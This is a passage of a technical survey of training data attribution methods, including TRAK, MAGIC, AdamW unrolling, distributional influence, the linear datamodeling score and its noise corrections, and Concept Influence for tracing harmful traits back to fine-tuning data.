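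TRAK, a method from 2023, keeps a form of curvature but shortens the gradients. It first approximates the model's output as a linear function of the parameters near their final values. It then multiplies each gradient by a random matrix, which shortens the gradient from $d$ numbers, one per parameter, to a much smaller number $k$ while roughly preserving the similarities between gradients. A standard formula for linear models then approximates the effect of leaving out each example. Users usually average the results over several trained models.

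Tong, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong*, worked out how much error each step of TRAK can add. The leave-one-out formula adds little. The linear approximation can add an error as large as the influence itself, and the random projection can add another large error. TRAK therefore does not preserve the exact ranking of the training examples, but it does separate strongly influential examples from weakly influential ones.

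The proof compares two extremes, an example's influence on itself and its influence on an unrelated case. The first is larger by a factor that grows with the size of the model's true parameter vector. Projecting from $d$ to $k$ dimensions multiplies this factor by about $\sqrt{k/d}$, so a factor of 100 falls to about 10 if the projection keeps 1% of the dimensions. Most documents an auditor cares about lie between these extremes, where the theory guarantees much less. The main results also cover only models with fewer parameters than training examples.

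#### Following the training run

Other methods trace how a small change at one training step carries through all the later steps, which is called unrolling. These methods don't assume that training reached a minimum, but their formula has to match the way the developer trained the model. Deng, Hu and colleagues point out in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* (2026) that existing formulas assume stochastic gradient descent (SGD), in which each update is proportional to the current gradient. Developers train most modern models with AdamW, which also uses earlier gradients and scales each parameter's update separately.

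Deng and colleagues derived a formula for AdamW and compared its estimates, and those of the uncorrected formula, with actual retraining that left an example out of a single update. For GPT-2 at the highest learning rate they tried, the AdamW formula raised the rank correlation with the true effects from 0.37 to 0.73. For Llama 3.2 1B, it raised the correlation from 0.33 to 0.67 at the lowest learning rate, but only from 0.16 to 0.28 at the highest. Most of the remaining error came from the first-order approximation, which gets less accurate with larger updates and with more steps between the example and the end of training.

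Ilyas and Engstrom's method, MAGIC, computes the derivative exactly. It works backwards from the last training step to the first, calculating how the documents in each batch affected the output through that step's update, and adds up these contributions. Ilyas and Engstrom removed random sets of 1% of the training data and compared MAGIC's predictions with retrained models. The rank correlation was 0.96 for an image classifier, against about 0.25 for the best existing methods. It was 0.97 for fine-tuning Gemma 2B, where the existing methods did no better than guessing. MAGIC's accuracy fell when they removed up to 20% of the data, because even an exact derivative predicts the effects of large changes poorly.

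The comparison favours MAGIC in one respect, because Ilyas and Engstrom fixed the starting weights and the data order, so the target was the effect on one particular model. EK-FAC and TRAK are usually meant to estimate an average over seeds. A developer can also get that average from MAGIC by repeating it with several seeds.

For each output, MAGIC takes three to five times as much computation as training the model. The output can be an average over many questions, so explaining a general tendency to refuse takes only one calculation, while explaining 1,000 separate answers takes 1,000. The training procedure must also be smooth, meaning that a small change in the weight given to a document changes the derivative only slightly. Many standard procedures aren't smooth, and the developer has to modify them before training, so this can't be done for a model that already exists. Ilyas and Engstrom's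 simple workaround is to treat the model's weights after a few hundred steps as the starting point, but the scores then leave out the effect of all the data used before that.

### Effects on the spread of outputs

Training data can also change how much models vary between seeds. Suppose models refuse 12% of medical questions on average whether or not they were trained on the forum posts, but the standard deviation between seeds is 1 percentage point with the posts and 5 without them. The posts' average influence on the refusal rate is zero. Yet if the rates are normally distributed, removing the posts raises the chance that a model refuses over 20% of the questions from almost zero to about 5%.

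Mlodozeniec and colleagues therefore define influence as a difference between the distribution of outputs from models trained with the data and the distribution from models trained without it. The auditor may compare the means or variances of the two distributions, or compute the Wasserstein distance between them. For two normal distributions with the same mean, this distance is the difference between their standard deviations, which is 4 points in the example.

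In a small regression problem, removing one training point shifted the average prediction most, but removing a different point changed the distribution of predictions most, as measured by Wasserstein distance. Removing this second point moved the average only modestly but made the predictions vary much more from run to run. On a set of handwritten digits, influence functions identified images whose removal was predicted to reduce the variance without changing the mean much, and retraining confirmed the prediction.

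This work also gives influence functions a better justification. Let $r_t$ be the derivative of the weights after step $t$ with respect to $\varepsilon$. Near a minimum, an SGD step with learning rate $\eta$ changes it, on average over the choice of batch, to

$$r_{t+1} = (I - \eta H)\, r_t + \frac{\eta}{N} \nabla \ell_k$$

This stops changing when $H r = \frac{1}{N}\nabla \ell_k$, which is the equation for the influence function. Mlodozeniec and colleagues prove a version of this for SGD with a gradually falling learning rate. Their result only requires training to settle at a local minimum, so models from different seeds may end up at different minima. The developer can calculate the influence at each one to approximate the whole distribution of models trained without the example.

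The result holds for sufficiently long training and leaves out movement in directions where the loss is completely flat. In a test on a small network that predicts the strength of concrete, the correlation between influence functions and unrolling reached about 0.9 late in training. Training of large models often stops well before it converges, so the two methods may agree less for these models.

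### Checking an estimate

The usual check is the linear datamodeling score (LDS), which tests whether attribution scores predict the outputs of retrained models, much as a datamodel does:

1. Draw $M$ random subsets of the training data, often half of it each time.
2. Train $R$ models with different seeds on each subset and average their outputs.
3. Predict the output for each subset by adding up the scores of the examples in it.
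4. Calculate the rank correlation between the predicted and actual outputs across the subsets, and average it over many test cases.

A low score may mean that the attribution method is poor, but it can also come from the check itself. *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* (Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse, 2026) separates the effects of noise in the retrained models, noise in the attribution method and using too few subsets.

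#### Noise in the retrained models

Let $\lambda$ be the variance between seeds divided by the variance that the choice of subset causes. If the true correlation is $\rho$, averaging over $R$ seeds gives an expected correlation, for many subsets, of

$$\rho_R = \frac{\rho}{\sqrt{1 + \lambda/R}}$$

The reliability of the retrained outputs, $1/(1 + \lambda/R)$, is the share of their variance that comes from the data rather than the seeds. Suppose a developer trains two models on each subset and averages their outputs. These averages have a variance of 10 across subsets, and the outputs of models trained on the same subset have a variance of 12. Seed noise then accounts for 12/2 = 6 of the 10, which leaves 4 for the data and gives a reliability of 4/10 = 0.4. A method with a true correlation of 0.9 would have a measured correlation of about $0.9 \times \sqrt{0.4} \approx 0.57$.

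The developer can use the same calculation to correct for the noise, by estimating it from the differences between seeds, subtracting it and dividing 0.57 by $\sqrt{0.4}$ to recover 0.9. Without this correction, using more subsets would only give a more precise estimate of the wrong value, 0.57.

Vary and colleagues estimated $\lambda$ for three common benchmarks. The table shows the measured correlation that a method with a true correlation of 0.9 would get on each. The formula applies to the ordinary correlation, but in their experiments the rank correlation differed from it by at most about 0.02.

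| Benchmark | $\lambda$ | 1 seed | 5 seeds | 20 seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image classifier (ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10) | 3.43 | 0.43 | 0.69 | 0.83 |
| BERT on question answering (QNLI) | 0.19 | 0.83 | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| GPT-2 on Wikipedia text (WikiText-2) | 0.39 | 0.76 | 0.87 | 0.89 |

A score of 0.7 on the image benchmark could reflect a better method than a score of 0.8 on the BERT one. With the correction, two seeds per subset were enough to estimate the conventional five-seed score, reducing the number of training runs to between a fifth and a half of what was otherwise needed. The correction is fragile when the data explain very little of the variance, because it divides by a small and uncertain number.

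Seed noise doesn't explain every low score. On the GPT-2 benchmark, EK-FAC averaged over ten models scored 0.464 with five seeds, and removing the seed noise would raise this only to about 0.48. At that correlation, the method would rank two random subsets correctly about two times out of three.

#### Noise in the method and too few subsets

Attribution scores also depend on which trained model supplies the gradients and on any random projection. Averaging over $E$ models reduces this noise in the same way, so if the ratio of noise to signal is $c$ for one model, the correlation is proportional to $1/\sqrt{1 + c/E}$. With $c = 2$, a method that scores 0.40 with two models should score about 0.54 with 20. Vary and colleagues' forecasts of this kind, mostly from two models, were within 0.01 of the measured values. The auditor should treat this correction differently from the one for seed noise,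 which makes the method look worse than it is. Noise in the method is a real error in the scores the auditor uses, so an auditor who runs the method on one model can't claim the accuracy it would have with 20.

With few subsets, the rank correlation is also biased, usually towards zero. If $\tau$ is Kendall's correlation, which is based on the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order, the bias is

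$$\frac{3(\tau - \rho)}{M + 1}$$

When the true rank correlation is 0.5, $\tau$ is typically about 0.35. With four subsets, the average score would then be 0.41 instead of 0.5, and with 100 subsets it would be off by less than 0.005. Averaging over thousands of test cases doesn't remove this bias, because it affects all of them. After correcting for it, Vary and colleagues needed 32 subsets to match the accuracy of 96 on the image benchmark.

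#### What the score leaves out

The LDS uses only ranks, so a method can score well while getting the size of every effect wrong. Ilyas and Engstrom had to rescale the predictions of TRAK and EK-FAC before plotting them because the predictions had the wrong order of magnitude. The size matters to a developer who wants to know whether the forum posts raised the refusal rate by 1 point or by 10.

The score also concerns random subsets. Removing all the posts from one forum isn't random, and it takes out similar documents, which are the most likely to substitute for one another. *STRIDE* (Dagli, Harrasse and colleagues, 2026) reports the highest LDS among the methods it compared for pretraining data. Its method learns small adjustments to a model's internal activations that imitate training on different subsets, then computes each document's share of the effect. But it also penalises adjustments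 whose effects aren't additive across documents, so it's poorly suited to detecting substitutes.

### Tracing a trait instead of a single answer

An auditor who has found a biased or harmful tendency usually wants to know where the tendency came from, not why the model gave one particular answer. Kowal and colleagues argue that scores for a single answer tend to pick out training documents with similar wording. Their method, Concept Influence, changes only the first factor of the influence function. If $a(x; \theta)$ is the list of activations in one layer for a prompt $x$, and $v$ is a direction in which the activations move when the model shows the trait, the output becomes

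$$f(\theta) = v^{\top} a(x; \theta)$$

The rest of the calculation stays the same. In one example, a fine-tuned model answered a question about revenge with violent advice that also mentioned identity checks and privacy law. Ordinary influence functions linked the answer to training documents on legal terms, tax relief and food. Concept Influence, using a direction for "evil" behaviour, linked the answer to documents about conspiracy theories, crime and historical oppression.

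The main experiments tested the scores by retraining. Kowal and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B on four datasets, each half harmless and half harmful. The harmful halves contained bad medical advice, insecure code, misaligned opinions or wrong solutions to maths problems. A language model then rated how evil or sycophantic the fine-tuned model's answers were, from 0 to 100. The researchers removed the training examples with the highest or lowest scores and fine-tuned again.

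Removing the highest-scoring examples substantially reduced the trait in every setting. Training only on the top 10% to 20% could produce a more evil model than training on the full dataset. With insecure code, the evil score was about 1 after training on the full dataset and about ten times as high after training on the selected part. Kowal and colleagues report that Concept Influence beat ordinary influence functions on all four datasets, although they claim only comparable performance in their abstract.

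They also tested two shortcuts that need no gradients. The projection difference measures how much further a training answer lies along $v$ than the model's own answer to the same prompt. The vector filter measures only how far the training answer lies along $v$. The times are for scoring 1,000 examples, and those for the first two methods exclude preparing the inverse Hessian.

| Method | Seconds |
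|---|---|
| Influence function | 1,161 |
| Concept Influence | 1,170 |
| Projection difference | 142 |
| Vector filter | 57 |

The shortcuts worked well when the harmful examples resembled the behaviour being measured. They were less reliable on the maths mistakes, where the vector filter sometimes failed completely to find the harmful examples. A wrong sum doesn't resemble evil behaviour, so a method that only checks for resemblance will miss it even if training on it makes the model worse.

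In a more realistic test, the researchers fine-tuned Qwen2 7B on OASST1, a public collection of conversations written by people, of which 2% to 3% are toxic. Fine-tuning on all of the English conversations raised a measure of conversational ability from 38 to 67 and the evil score from about 0.5 to 2.3. Fine-tuning on only the 5% that the vector filter rated safest produced the same conversational ability, with an evil score of 0.8. This was the best result among several methods and many cut-offs, so a repeat would probably show a smaller benefit. A fair comparison is with a random 5%, because fine-tuning on less data may change the model less whichever conversations are chosen.

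### How far the methods agree

Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, compared 12 ways of scoring documents on seven models and five tasks. The methods used gradients, the model's internal states, text embeddings from other models, or shared words. Rankings from different types of method had little in common, and the correlation between gradient and embedding methods was negligible.

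They also tested whether one method's scores could predict which of two documents another method would rank higher. Guessing would give an accuracy of 0.5. Accuracy was consistently above 0.75 only when both methods belonged to the same family. Between families, it exceeded 0.65 only for embedding and shared-word methods.

Schoenegger and Roth found that gradient similarity and the method that adds the Hessian had almost no rank correlation on average, yet each predicted the other's pairwise choices well. Rank correlation and pairwise accuracy measure nearly the same thing, but the prediction rule fits a separate coefficient for each test case, and that coefficient can be negative. An accuracy of 0.75 therefore corresponds to a Kendall correlation of about 0.5 or −0.5. If the average correlation is near zero, the methods must agree on some test cases and roughly reverse each other's order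 on others. Schoenegger and Roth suggest that one method can stand in for another even when the full rankings disagree, but an auditor couldn't tell which cases were reversed without running both.

The ranking of methods can also depend on the check used. Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, took one extra training step on the documents that each method ranked highest and measured how much the probability of a generated text changed. For a model trained on Wikipedia, the top document chosen by BM25, a word-matching formula from search engines, changed the probability by 159% on average. The top document chosen by TrackStar, a gradient method, changed it by 3.9%, and a random document changed it by 1.6%. This check favours documents that share words with the text, because extra training on similar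 wording makes the text more probable even if the model didn't originally learn it from those documents. The researchers also retrained models without the top-ranked documents, and their own method performed best, but they tested only four texts this way.

Because the methods disagree this much, someone could run several and report only the one that supports their claim, a risk Schoenegger and Roth raise themselves. The auditor should choose the method and the measured output before seeing any scores. Even then, the scores from one method only suggest which documents to test. A low rank doesn't rule a document out, since a method from another family might rank it near the top.

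Suppose an influence function ranks the forum posts as the main cause of the refusals. The developer can test this by retraining the model 20 times with different seeds, once without the posts and 19 times without an equally large random set of documents. The null hypothesis is that removing the posts has the same effect as removing a random set. If the model trained without the posts refuses less often than all 19 others, the rank p-value is 1/20, or 0.05. The p-value is valid even if the influence function's ranking is wrong, because the developer used it only to choose which documents to test.
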